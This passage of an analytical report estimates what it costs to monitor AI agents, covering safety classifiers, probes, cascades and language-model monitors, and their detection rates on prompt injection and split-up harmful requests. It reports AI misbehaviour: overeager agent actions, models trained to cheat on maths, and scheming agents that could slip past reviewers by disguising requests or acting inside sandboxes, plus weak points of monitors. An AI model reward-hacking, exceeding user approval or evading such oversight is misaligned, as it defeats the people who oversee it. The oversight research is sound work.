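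*Meek Models* gives a theoretical reason to expect cheap models to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can never pay more than one cent per million tokens. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, this user can run a model ten times larger, trained with about 100 times as much computation. Each further increase in training computation also improves a model's predictions by less than the last, so the user's disadvantage shrinks rapidly. They found some evidence of this on a general-knowledge benchmark, where models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had been closing the gap with the best models.

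However, Gundlach and colleagues took the ninefold yearly fall in price from Epoch AI's earlier data, so their calculation can't confirm that prices fall that fast. It applies to models that are trained to predict human text and answer without long reasoning. They are unsure whether it holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on data the models generate themselves. They also calculate that the best models keep their advantage longer on tasks where several steps must all be right. Connecting scattered clues in a long transcript may be such a task.

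### What could stop the fall

A shortage of chips limits how far inference prices can fall for buyers, even as inference gets cheaper to provide. Google was still "supply constrained" in July 2026, according to Pichai, in the same quarter that the cost of an AI Mode response reached its lowest level. When demand for computing exceeds supply, the price of chip time depends on what the highest bidder will pay. Monitoring uses the same chips as paid work, so an operator has to match what other customers would pay, and a developer that runs a monitor on its own chips gives up revenue from selling that capacity.

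Supply is growing quickly, though. Pichai expected Google's capital spending, which covers training and other services as well as inference, to reach $180 to $190 billion in 2026, about six times its 2022 level. Google's monthly token volume grew 330-fold in the two years to May 2026. Many of those tokens may have come from small models, but Google could not have achieved an increase that large without getting far more tokens from each chip. Such gains can offset higher chip rents, and may have done so in 2026.

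Electricity sets a firmer limit, because a chip uses power however cheap it is to buy. A rough calculation suggests that this limit is still some way off. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 10 cents an hour. Renting the chip cost $3.10 an hour in late November, so if everything except electricity became free, the cost of a given answer could fall about 30-fold with no improvement in energy efficiency.

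For the cost of inference to fall 125-fold, inference would also have to use about a quarter as much energy, which seems achievable by 2030. On unchanged hardware, the energy efficiency of AI models has recently improved about 1.8-fold a year, which would amount to nearly sixfold over three years. Pichai says Google's newest chips also deliver up to twice the performance per watt. Combining these gains with the 30-fold reduction in other costs gives a limit of roughly 350-fold, though the actual reduction would be smaller because chips and buildings will never be free. Electricity therefore doesn't rule out the central forecast, but the upper ends of the ranges would require energy efficiency to improve much faster than it has.

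The size of the smallest model that can do a job also limits how far the cost of inference can fall. Denain thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however well it is distilled from a larger one. Heavily distilled models also tend to fail more easily on unfamiliar inputs.

Once models reached the minimum size, the price would keep falling, but only at something like Gartner's rate for a model of fixed size, because the largest source of savings would be gone. If they reached it after one year of fivefold decline, the price would fall about 13-fold over three years (5 × 1.6 × 1.6). If they reached it after two years, the price would fall about 40-fold. Both totals are well below the central forecast, though within the 90 percent range when K is 0.6.

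How small a monitor can be depends on its job. Trained classifiers and probes are already far smaller than a general agent. But a monitor that has to follow an agent through a long software engineering task and recognise subtle sabotage probably needs many of the same abilities as the agent, so its price would stop falling rapidly much sooner than that of a monitor with a simpler job.

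## What does it cost to monitor an AI system today?

Monitoring can add from about 1 percent to more than 100 percent to the cost of running an AI system. The cheapest monitors are small classifiers that look for one kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons. The most expensive are language models that reread an agent's whole run each time it takes a step. Most published measurements are of the small classifiers, so estimates for long agent runs rely more on arithmetic.

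### The cost of a language-model monitor

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for what a language-model monitor costs over one run:

cost = p_in × Σ V_t + p_out × n × Σ o_t

The sums cover every point t at which the monitor gives a verdict. V_t is the number of tokens it reads at that point, and o_t is the number it writes. The prices per input and output token are p_in and p_out. Some operators ask for each verdict n times and average the scores, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Only the output is multiplied by n, since the monitor can give several verdicts after reading the transcript once.

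Take an agent run of 50 steps, each the same size as in the earlier ten-step run, so that it grows by 2,000 tokens a step. A monitor that reads everything once reads 100,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole run at every step reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the next, and 100,000 at the last:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000

The table shows the cost of both kinds of monitor at the rates used earlier, with GPT-6.2 Astra as the agent, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as the monitor, and 200 tokens per verdict. The agent itself costs $2.92 with caching.

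| What the monitor does | Input tokens | Cost | Share of the agent's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the finished run once, gives one verdict | 100,000 | $0.20 | 7% |
| Reads each step once, gives 50 verdicts | 100,000 | $0.30 | 10% |
| Rereads everything at every step, with caching | 2,550,000 | $0.60 | 20% |
| Rereads everything at every step, without caching | 2,550,000 | $5.20 | 178% |

The formula omits caching, which makes the largest difference here, cutting the cost of the most thorough monitor by 89 percent.

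The agent also rereads its run, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that a coding agent's final answer is only a small fraction of the tokens it uses. In this example the agent reads 2.45 million tokens, nearly as many as the monitor. The monitor's reading grows with the square of the number of steps, but the agent's reading grows in a similar way, so the monitor's cost hardly changes as a percentage of the agent's bill. Doubling the run to 100 steps raises the cached monitor's cost from $0.60 to $1.69 and the agent's bill from $2.92 to $7.86, which moves the percentage only from 20 to 21.

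The price of the monitor's model relative to the agent's matters more. If GPT-6.2 Astra monitored itself, the share would be 81 percent, because Astra costs four times as much per token as Sol. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* likewise estimates that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost.

The monitor's output can also become expensive. If it wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict instead of 200, the cached cost would rise from $0.60 to $1.50, or 51 percent of the agent's bill. Pramod and colleagues found that asking monitors to reason step by step multiplied their output by 38 to 113, in one case from 156 tokens a run to 17,577. Detection got slightly better with one monitor model and slightly worse with the other.

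Pramod and colleagues also describe an expensive configuration mistake. When they left a model's built-in reasoning mode on, the model used up its output allowance before giving a score. Its output rose from 3,900 to 13,900 tokens a run, and its verdicts were little or no better than chance. The monitor still returned a number every time, so an operator who looked only at the bill might have assumed the extra spending was buying more thorough checks. They suggest counting how many different scores a monitor gives, because that number fell from 303 to 10 in this case.

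Reading fewer tokens doesn't always save money. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reports on a monitor for long agent runs that used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, about 90 percent of them input, plus 2,300 to 3,400 to set up each run. At that rate, 50 steps would take roughly 180,000 to 240,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what the full rereading takes. But without caching, those tokens would cost 51 to 67 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, about the same as rereading everything with caching.

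### Small classifiers and probes

A much smaller model can look for a single kind of harm, but the cost of running even a small model adds up when it reads everything. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, increased computing costs by 23.7 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate an increase of about 25 percent from using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to filter requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both percentages are relative to the cost of running the guarded model.

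In that 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the second reading by reusing computation that the guarded model had already done. One method was the probe. The other relied on the fact that a language model processes text through a stack of layers. They copied the last layer and retrained the copy to judge whether a prompt was harmful, while it shared all the earlier layers with the original. They tested both methods on harmless prompts and about 6,500 harmful ones, some from people trying to get past earlier classifiers.

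| Method | Extra computing, as a share of the guarded model's | Extra computing for a separate classifier of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about 25% |
| Probe, with a question about harm added to the prompt | 3% | 2% to 9% |
| Probe alone | 0.1% | 2% to 9% |

Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The retrained layer also needs the added question, and processing that question seems to account for most of its 4.25 percent, so a layer that used less compute would not save much.

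The figures for the retrained layer and the plain probe are illustrative, because the true ones depend on design details that Anthropic keeps confidential. A probe probably adds much less than 0.1 percent to the model's computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. By the same rule of thumb, two operations per parameter, Gemma itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001 percent.

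A probe is only this cheap if it runs inside the software that serves the guarded model. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measured a similar monitor that ran separately, so the model had to process the whole conversation again at each check. If the monitor were built into the agent's own software, it would need only the probe's arithmetic, with as few as 4,096 learned weights. An operator that can't modify its serving software would pay for the repeated processing, and could lose most of the probe's cost advantage over a small separate classifier.

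Training a probe can also be expensive. The Gemini researchers found that training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. They then developed probes that learned only from short prompts and did about as well on long ones. The developer pays to train each probe only once, so this cost matters little to a company with Google's traffic, but it could be a large part of a small operator's budget.

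### What Constitutional Classifiers++ saved

*Constitutional Classifiers++* has the most detailed public figures on how the cost of a working safeguard came down. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, all of which looked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | How it works | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
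| Last generation | One classifier reads the prompt and a smaller one reads the answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the prompt, then the answer in the light of it | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier screens everything and a larger one reads about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe screens everything and a classifier reads about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

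The exchange classifier costs more than the previous generation because the larger of its two models now processes the answers as well as the prompts. The headline saving of more than 40-fold (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43) is relative to this exchange classifier.

A newer classifier model and more efficient software account for about a factor of three of the 40-fold saving. The remaining factor of about 14 came from using a probe to select which exchanges the classifier reads. An operator that adds a probe to an already efficient classifier should therefore expect a saving closer to 14-fold than 40-fold.

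The researchers tested the production system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. In this shadow deployment, the system judged live requests without acting on its verdicts, and it flagged 0.05 percent of them. The rate was 0.38 percent for the first Constitutional Classifiers and 0.036 percent for the two-stage cascade, so the last eightfold saving came with a few more refusals. That saving did not make the system easier to get past in about 1,700 hours of adversarial testing.

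The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the cost of the last-generation classifiers, not of the cost of running Claude. If those classifiers added 23.7 percent to the guarded model's computing, the production system adds about 0.8 percent. Anthropic estimates roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model, so the overhead was probably higher on Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic ran the test.

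### The cascade formula

In a cascade, every request pays for the screen, and some also pay for the second stage. If the screen costs c₁ per request, the second stage costs c₂, and the screen escalates a fraction f of requests, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues used this formula in their 2025 study, with f as the share of harmless prompts that the screen passes on. They left out harmful prompts because these are a negligible part of real traffic.

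Suppose a probe that costs 0.1 percent of the guarded model's computing screens everything, and sends 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier that costs 25 percent:

0.1% + 5.5% × 25% = 1.5%

Running the classifier on everything would cost 25 percent, so the cascade is about 17 times cheaper. The calculation combines figures from different systems, but the result is close to Anthropic's published estimate of roughly 1 percent. It should be a little higher than that estimate, because the 25 percent figure comes from an older classifier that costs more to run than the one in the production system.

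The formula also shows which part of a cascade is worth improving. In the two-stage system above, the screen cost about a third as much as the second stage and escalated about 10 percent of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second stage's cost. The screen accounted for 77 percent of that total, so the obvious way to save money was to use a cheaper screen. With a probe as the screen, the second stage accounts for 93 percent of the cost. Making the probe free would therefore save little, but halving the escalation rate would cut the total from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

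Using two thresholds can reduce how often a probe escalates. The Gemini researchers tested a cascade in which the probe cleared prompts with low scores, flagged those with high scores, and sent only the ones in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests.

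Strictly, f should be the share of tokens that the screen escalates, since the second stage costs more on a long request than on a short one. The Gemini researchers describe a setting that sends 8 percent of prompts to Flash. If that setting is also the one that costs a fiftieth (2 percent) as much, the escalated prompts must have been much shorter than average. If a screen mostly escalated long prompts, the cascade would cost more than its escalation rate suggests.

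### Monitors that approve a coding agent's actions

Anthropic and OpenAI both use language models to approve the actions of coding agents, but their accounts don't give the cost as a share of the agent's bill. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". By August 2026, Anthropic was describing the overhead as a small number of extra tokens per tool call. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, reports that since September the check has run on Anthropic's servers by default, and that business and cloud customers aren't charged for it either. Anthropic could hardly afford that if the check cost nearly as much as the agent, but free checks also encourage people to use the product, so the lack of a charge doesn't show how much the check costs.

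Auto mode's monitor might cost little to run because it reads only user messages and tool calls, and its first pass writes a single token. Anthropic explains that the second pass reads almost exactly the same text as the first, so nearly all of its input comes from the cache.

Suppose that in the 50-step run, tool calls make up 300 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, and the monitor checks every call and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning on the 8.5 percent that reach the second pass. At GPT-6.2 Sol's prices, the monitoring would cost about 12 cents, or 4 percent of the agent's bill, compared with 20 percent for the cached monitor that rereads everything. This estimate excludes the monitor's own instructions, which would add a few cents. In Anthropic's tests on overeager actions, where an agent goes further than its user would approve, the monitor did better without the agent's explanations and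 the tools' results.

OpenAI saves money by checking fewer actions. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks access to the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, judged the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

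Checking only 7.2 percent of actions can cost more than 7.2 percent as much as checking all of them. In the 50-step run, it would mean three or four reviews. If each review had to read the run so far and the cache had expired since the last one, the reading would cost about 37 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices. Checking all 50 steps with caching costs 60 cents, so the operator would save less than 40 percent. A reviewer that needs only the latest request and a little context would avoid the expense of rereading the run.

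The share of actions that need review also varies with how the customer sets up the sandbox. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the reviewer had taken far more turns over a month than the models the customer had selected. This one anecdote shows that reviews can be frequent, but not that they are expensive, because a turn can be very short.

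### From narrow harms to long agent runs

The 1 percent overhead of Constitutional Classifiers++ covers one group of harms, weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Each further kind of harm needs its own training data and perhaps its own classifier. If a developer ran ten separate cascades at 1.5 percent each, the total overhead would be 15 percent. Sharing one second stage among them would lower that total, but each added probe would still increase the escalated traffic.

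The low overheads also come mostly from tests on prompts or short conversations. The 2025 study of probes and retrained layers used only prompts, and the Gemini probes read only what the user sends. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers for Constitutional Classifiers++, they cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, a fifth as long as the 50-step run. In the Gemini study, one standard type of probe missed about 10 percent of harmful requests in short prompts and 88 percent in very long ones. New probe designs in the same study largely fixed this, but the long prompts were single requests surrounded by computer code, which is a simpler problem than harm that develops over many steps.

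A cascade also saves less on a long run, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a probe escalated 5.5 percent of an agent's harmless steps, independently of one another. The chance of at least one escalation in 50 steps would be

1 − 0.945⁵⁰ = 94%

If the second stage then had to read each flagged run in full, at 7 percent of the agent's bill, the cascade would cost 0.1% + 94% × 7%, or 6.7 percent of the bill, compared with 7 percent for reading every run without screening. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster in certain runs, so fewer than 94 percent would need a full reading, but the saving could still be much smaller than the 17-fold saving on single exchanges.

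Whether an agent's action is acceptable can also depend on what the user wanted, as when it deletes a folder, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions by Anthropic's agents. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. To avoid that mistake, a monitor has to compare an action with everything the user has said, which a classifier for one dangerous subject does not have to do.

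Other harms only become visible across several steps. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on attacks in which a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. All nine monitor models that they tested both ways did better when reading the whole conversation than when reading one message at a time, so an operator worried about such attacks can't simply choose the cheapest option in the table.

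An agent that deliberately hides its intentions would be even harder to catch. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against this kind of scheming, because the agent could make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the agent's reasoning. That would mean reading much of what auto mode and Auto-review save money by skipping, so it would probably cost closer to the 7 to 20 percent for reading the full 50-step run, or to 81 percent if the monitor had to be as capable as the agent.

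## Does monitoring take a smaller share of spending as inference gets cheaper?

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of both the agent and the monitor, so it doesn't by itself reduce monitoring's share of spending. The share falls only if the monitor's cost drops faster than the agent's. That happens when an operator keeps upgrading to more capable agents but can still check them with a monitor of about the same ability. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a monitor of fixed ability may be enough for some attacks, such as prompt injection. For agents that get better at making bad behavior look innocent, the monitor probably has to improve too.

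### The share as a formula

The monitoring share is the product of two ratios:

share = (monitor tokens / agent tokens) × (monitor price / agent price)

Each price is an average over all the tokens in the run, whether new, cached or output. In the 50-step run priced earlier, the monitor that rereads everything with caching uses 2.56 million tokens and the agent uses 2.48 million, a ratio of 1.03. The monitor's tokens cost an average of 23 cents per million and the agent's cost $1.18, a ratio of 0.20. Multiplying the two ratios shows that the monitor costs about 20 percent as much as the agent.

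If both prices halve, their ratio stays the same, and so does the share. To see how the share changes over time, suppose that each year the agent's price falls by a factor of a, the monitor's price falls by a factor of m, and the number of monitor tokens per agent token grows by a factor of g. After t years,

share = starting share × (g × a / m)^t

The table starts from a share of 25 percent.

| What the monitor needs | Now | After one year | After two years |
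|---|---|---|---|
| Today's ability, at a price that falls fivefold a year while the agent's stays level | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| The same ability as the agent, so that both prices move together | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The same ability as the agent, and twice as many tokens each year for longer reasoning or repeated votes | 25% | 50% | 100% |

A monitor as capable as the agent can still start at 25 percent if it uses only a quarter as many tokens.

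An operator that always uses the best model can fairly assume that its agent's price per token will stay level, since flagship prices have shown little downward trend. But the cost of a task on the best model has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to bigger models and longer reasoning. A bigger model costs more per token, so a monitor of fixed ability takes a smaller share of the bill. Longer reasoning also gives the monitor more to read, so its share stays about the same unless it skips the reasoning.

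Some operators don't need a better agent every year. A company whose agent answers routine customer questions could keep the agent at the same level of ability as its price falls. Even with a monitor of fixed ability, the company's monitoring share would stay level if both prices fell at the same rate. The share could also rise, because the price of modest ability has fallen more slowly than the price of high ability. If the agent's price fell fivefold in a year and the monitor's only 1.7-fold, a share of 25 percent would become 74 percent. The ratio of the monitor's price to the agent's would stop rising at one, because the operator could then use the agent's own model as the monitor.

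### How far behind the agent can a monitor be?

A monitor that can lag the agent's ability by a limited amount is more likely than one that never has to improve or one that has to match the agent. We can measure this lag in years. If the best model's price per token stays level and the price of a given ability falls to a fifth each year, a model as good as last year's best costs a fifth as much as today's best.

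At that rate, a monitor that costs a quarter as much per token as the agent is about ten months behind it in capability. If a monitor ten months behind is always good enough, and it uses as many tokens as the agent, monitoring stays at 25 percent of agent spending indefinitely. If better agents require a monitor only five months behind, that share doubles to 50 percent.

A faster fall in prices also lowers monitoring's share of spending. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman estimates, a monitor ten months behind the agent would cost 11 percent as much. But a faster rate lowers the share only once. The share keeps shrinking only if the tolerable lag keeps growing, that is, if the monitor's task gets no harder as agents improve.

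### What a modest monitor can catch

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of two kinds of attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads. In the other kind, a user splits a harmful project into three to 13 innocent-looking requests. The monitors could flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. The researchers counted how many harmful transcripts each monitor flagged at all, and how many it first flagged in time, meaning after the agent committed to something harmful but no later than the act that completed the attack.

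The first four rows of this table use the same model, Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with different instructions. The last two use ready-made safety classifiers, which the researchers tested on a slightly easier set of split-up projects.

| Monitor | Split-up projects flagged | Flagged in time | Injections flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the agent's latest message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
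| Sees everything, judges the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | – |
| Sees everything, judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then scores them separately | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83% | 42% | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard | 69% | 27% | 24% | 21% |

The monitor that judged the whole conversation could not detect injections without also flagging at least 63 percent of harmless transcripts, which contained planted instructions that the agent had ignored. A monitor looking for harmful content reacts to the planted instruction whether or not the agent follows it, while one that judges the agent's actions can tell the two cases apart.

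For injections, these instructions mattered more than the size of the model. Each monitor's score reflects how well it ranked harmful transcripts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.81 when it judged actions, while eight larger models that judged the whole conversation scored between 0.50 and 0.69. Judging actions is also cheaper, because the monitor gives a verdict only on the agent's messages. An operator might therefore reduce monitoring's share of its spending by rewriting a prompt before it considers buying a better model.

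When the instructions were the same, the monitor's ability did affect the results. The next table covers monitors that are shown everything and judge the latest action. The four Qwen3.5 models differ mainly in size.

| Monitor model | Split-up projects flagged | Flagged in time | Injections flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 78% | 47% | 46% | 26% |
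| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 90% | 50% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 93% | 48% | 88% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 95% | 52% | 99.8% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94% | 43% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 49% | 97% | 89% |

For split-up projects, a model with 4 billion parameters was enough to get most of the benefit. Catching injections took a larger model, but the 27-billion-parameter one missed almost none, so a more capable model could hardly have done better. These results support the idea that a fixed level of ability can be enough. They also show that this level is getting cheaper, since the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model caught more injections than the older Llama model, which has almost eight times as many parameters.

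GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly as well as the best of them at a very low price. If it monitored GPT-6.2 Astra on the 50-step run and reread everything at every step without caching, the monitoring share would be 18 percent at Luna's price after the July 2026 cut, compared with 178 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

This result may not generalise to all monitoring, because Gemma wrote every agent message in the benchmark, so the test varied the monitor's ability but never the agent's. Gemma is also cheap to run. As its name indicates, it uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, so a 27-billion-parameter monitor does almost seven times as much arithmetic per token as the agent it checks. A monitor can therefore be adequate in this test without being cheap compared with the agent.

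The limit of 10 percent on false alarms is also generous. When the researchers lowered it to 2 percent, five of the six main combinations of Gemma's instructions and attack type had no usable threshold. An operator that can review only a few false alarms may need a more capable monitor than these detection rates suggest. No one in the test adapted an attack to the monitor either, which a real attacker would have good reason to do.

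### Harm that builds up gradually

All of the monitors were poor at identifying when split-up projects became harmful, and the best flagged only 56 percent of them in time. Going from 2 to 27 billion parameters raised the share of these projects flagged in time only from 47 to 52 percent, while the share of injections flagged in time rose from 26 to 94 percent.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each monitor after seeing the results. When they fixed Gemma's thresholds in advance, the share flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

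Almost all of the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing email, which the benchmark did not count as harmful until the agent committed to using what it had prepared. Two were on steps that were arguably already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. So some of the apparent failure comes from when the researchers chose to start counting steps as harmful, and many operators would want a warning about a phishing draft.

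Early flags are still a drawback when the agent would have stopped by itself. The researchers made copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent instead refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies, all before anything harmful had happened. Using a larger model did not fix this either, since the largest of the four Qwen3.5 models that saw the whole conversation flagged the most copies, at 40 percent.

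When inference gets cheaper, an operator can buy a more capable monitor for the same money. Within the range of models tested, that would greatly improve detection of injections but barely improve the timing of flags on split-up projects. Better instructions seem a more promising way to improve timing, since changing Gemma's instructions raised its figure from 17 to 50 percent.

### When the agent gets stronger

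To find out whether a monitor can stay the same while agents improve, researchers have to vary the agent as well. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) did this on a small scale by training eight models to cheat on mathematics problems, four through each of two loopholes. It then tested three versions of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, as monitors for detecting the cheating from the models' written reasoning.

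Larger monitors did better against every model, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not significantly better than the 14-billion one. Stronger models were also harder to catch. The researchers explain that a stronger model writes better reasoning, so its cheating looks more like honest work. They worry that such a model could escape the monitor altogether as the gap in ability between them closes.

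If stronger agents are harder to catch, an operator needs a better monitor to keep the same detection rate. But if a monitor five times the size adds little, the operator may spend a larger share on monitoring and still see the detection rate fall. A newer generation of monitors might do better than a larger model from the same generation, as happened with injections, but the experiment didn't test that.

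The evidence covers only short mathematics problems and models that are weak by late-2026 standards, but it suggests one reason the answer differs between harms. In a prompt injection, the transcript contains both the planted instruction and the agent's response, and a more capable agent doesn't make them harder to read. When the agent itself is the source of the deception, greater ability makes the deception harder for the monitor to detect.

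The length of a run may matter as much as deception. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that monitors now have to process runs of millions of tokens, which makes them more likely to miss something. The most relevant ability may be keeping track of a very long text. GPT-5.6 Luna scored half as well as GPT-5.5 on a test of this ability, so its good results on the benchmark's much shorter conversations may not carry over to a run that lasts all day.

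### Does more reasoning or voting help?

Using more tokens for monitoring can raise its share of spending even if prices don't change. In the 50-step run, a cached monitor that writes 200 tokens per verdict costs 20 percent as much as the agent. If it gave each verdict five times and averaged the scores, it would cost 34 percent as much as the agent. If each of those five verdicts took 2,000 tokens, it would cost 188 percent as much.

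Whether the extra tokens are worth buying depends on the model. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared monitors that mostly cost less than $10 per million output tokens. The share of misbehavior they missed ranged from below 10 percent to about 70 percent. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two inexpensive commercial models, did much better than most of the open-weight ones. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that answers without written reasoning missed far more than its counterpart that reasons first.

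Larger models gained much less from the step-by-step reasoning that Pramod and colleagues tested. With dozens of times as much output, Gemma's ranking of split-up projects improved by only 0.01 to 0.04, and that of Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) got slightly worse. Reasoning may make up for a small model's lack of ability, while a larger model can often judge the transcript without it. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different tasks and models. If it is right, operators would need to compare the total cost of a small model that writes a lot with that of a larger one that writes little.

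The value of repeated votes is also uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave one whole-number score per message, ranked split-up projects almost as well as the other models but flagged only 55 percent of the harmful ones. A threshold of 9 out of 10 produced too many false alarms, so the only threshold left was 10. Averaging five votes allows scores between whole numbers, which gives the operator more thresholds to choose from. But GPT-5.6 Luna also gave a single score and flagged 96 percent. The two ready-made classifiers produced finely graded scores more cheaply than repeated votes would, by using the probability that the model assigned to the word "unsafe" in a single short answer.

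Operators could also try to reduce the number of tokens a monitor reads. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* proposes that the agent report its own misbehavior in a short structured form, which a monitor then reviews. Reading a few reports would cost almost nothing compared with reading the whole run. But in the paper's tests, models never reported high-severity misbehavior. Self-reports might make minor problems cheaper to catch, but the monitor would still have to read the transcript to catch the serious ones.

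Given this evidence, the share of spending that goes to monitoring for prompt injection and similar attacks will probably fall, since modest models already detect them well. The share for monitoring deception by the agent itself is more likely to stay level or rise. An operator worried about both would need both kinds of monitor, and the deception monitor, which needs a more capable model, would eventually account for most of the monitoring bill as the other got cheaper.

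### What the share means in money

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If agents account for all of that, monitoring at 1 percent, about the overhead of the cheapest weapons safeguards, costs $24 a day. Monitoring at 25 percent costs $600 a day, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Having a monitor as capable as the agent reread everything costs more than $1,900 a day, based on the 81 percent share calculated earlier. OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower because it runs its models on computing it pays for itself, but the shares would be similar if the gap between price and cost is about the same for the agent and monitor models.

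At $50 an hour, a reviewer would work less than half an hour for $24 and 12 hours for $600. At the price of the 50-step run, $2,400 buys about 820 runs a day, so a reviewer with 12 hours would have less than a minute for each.

Monitoring's share of spending can change differently from the dollar amount spent on it. The next table starts with a workload that today costs $2,400 a day for agents and $600 a day for monitoring. It shows the costs two years from now if the agents use the same number of tokens, the price of a given level of ability falls fivefold each year, and the price of the best model stays the same.

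| After two years | Agents | Monitoring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and monitor both keep today's ability | $96 | $24 | 25% |
| Agents improve with the best models, monitor keeps today's ability | $2,400 | $24 | 1% |
| Agents and monitor both improve with the best models | $2,400 | $600 | 25% |
| As above, and the monitor's tokens double each year | $2,400 | $2,400 | 100% |

Monitoring becomes 25 times cheaper in both of the first two rows, but its share of spending stays at 25 percent in one and falls to 1 percent in the other, entirely because the operator spends different amounts on agents. If the work is worth as much as before, monitoring at a 25 percent share is now much easier to afford, because the operator pays $24 for protection that used to cost $600.

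In the third row, monitoring's share is also 25 percent, but monitoring the same number of tokens costs as much as it did at the start. The operator gets better agents and a better monitor but saves nothing on oversight. A constant share therefore comes with savings on oversight only if the price of the monitor's tokens is falling.

Greater use of AI can also cancel out any saving per token. Suppose an operator has a fixed monitoring budget of $24 a day at a 25 percent share. Today that covers 4 percent of a researcher's agent activity. If both prices fall fivefold a year and the researcher does the same amount of work, the $24 covers 20 percent after one year and everything after two. If the researcher responds to the lower prices by using five times as much AI each year, the $24 still covers only 4 percent.

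Agent use at OpenAI has recently grown faster than that. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an Epoch AI data note by Emberson, values the agents' work at list prices, so the doubling is in dollars. Three more months at that pace would raise spending from $2,400 a day to $19,200 and a 25 percent monitoring bill from $600 to $4,800. The fixed $24 would then cover half a percent of the activity.

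## How should a limited monitoring budget be spent?

An operator that can't afford to check everything closely should check every action it can't undo, even if only with a cheap monitor, and read a random sample of the rest. Human reviewers should spend their time on the cases with the most at stake, because their work doesn't get cheaper when inference does.

### What a sample can catch

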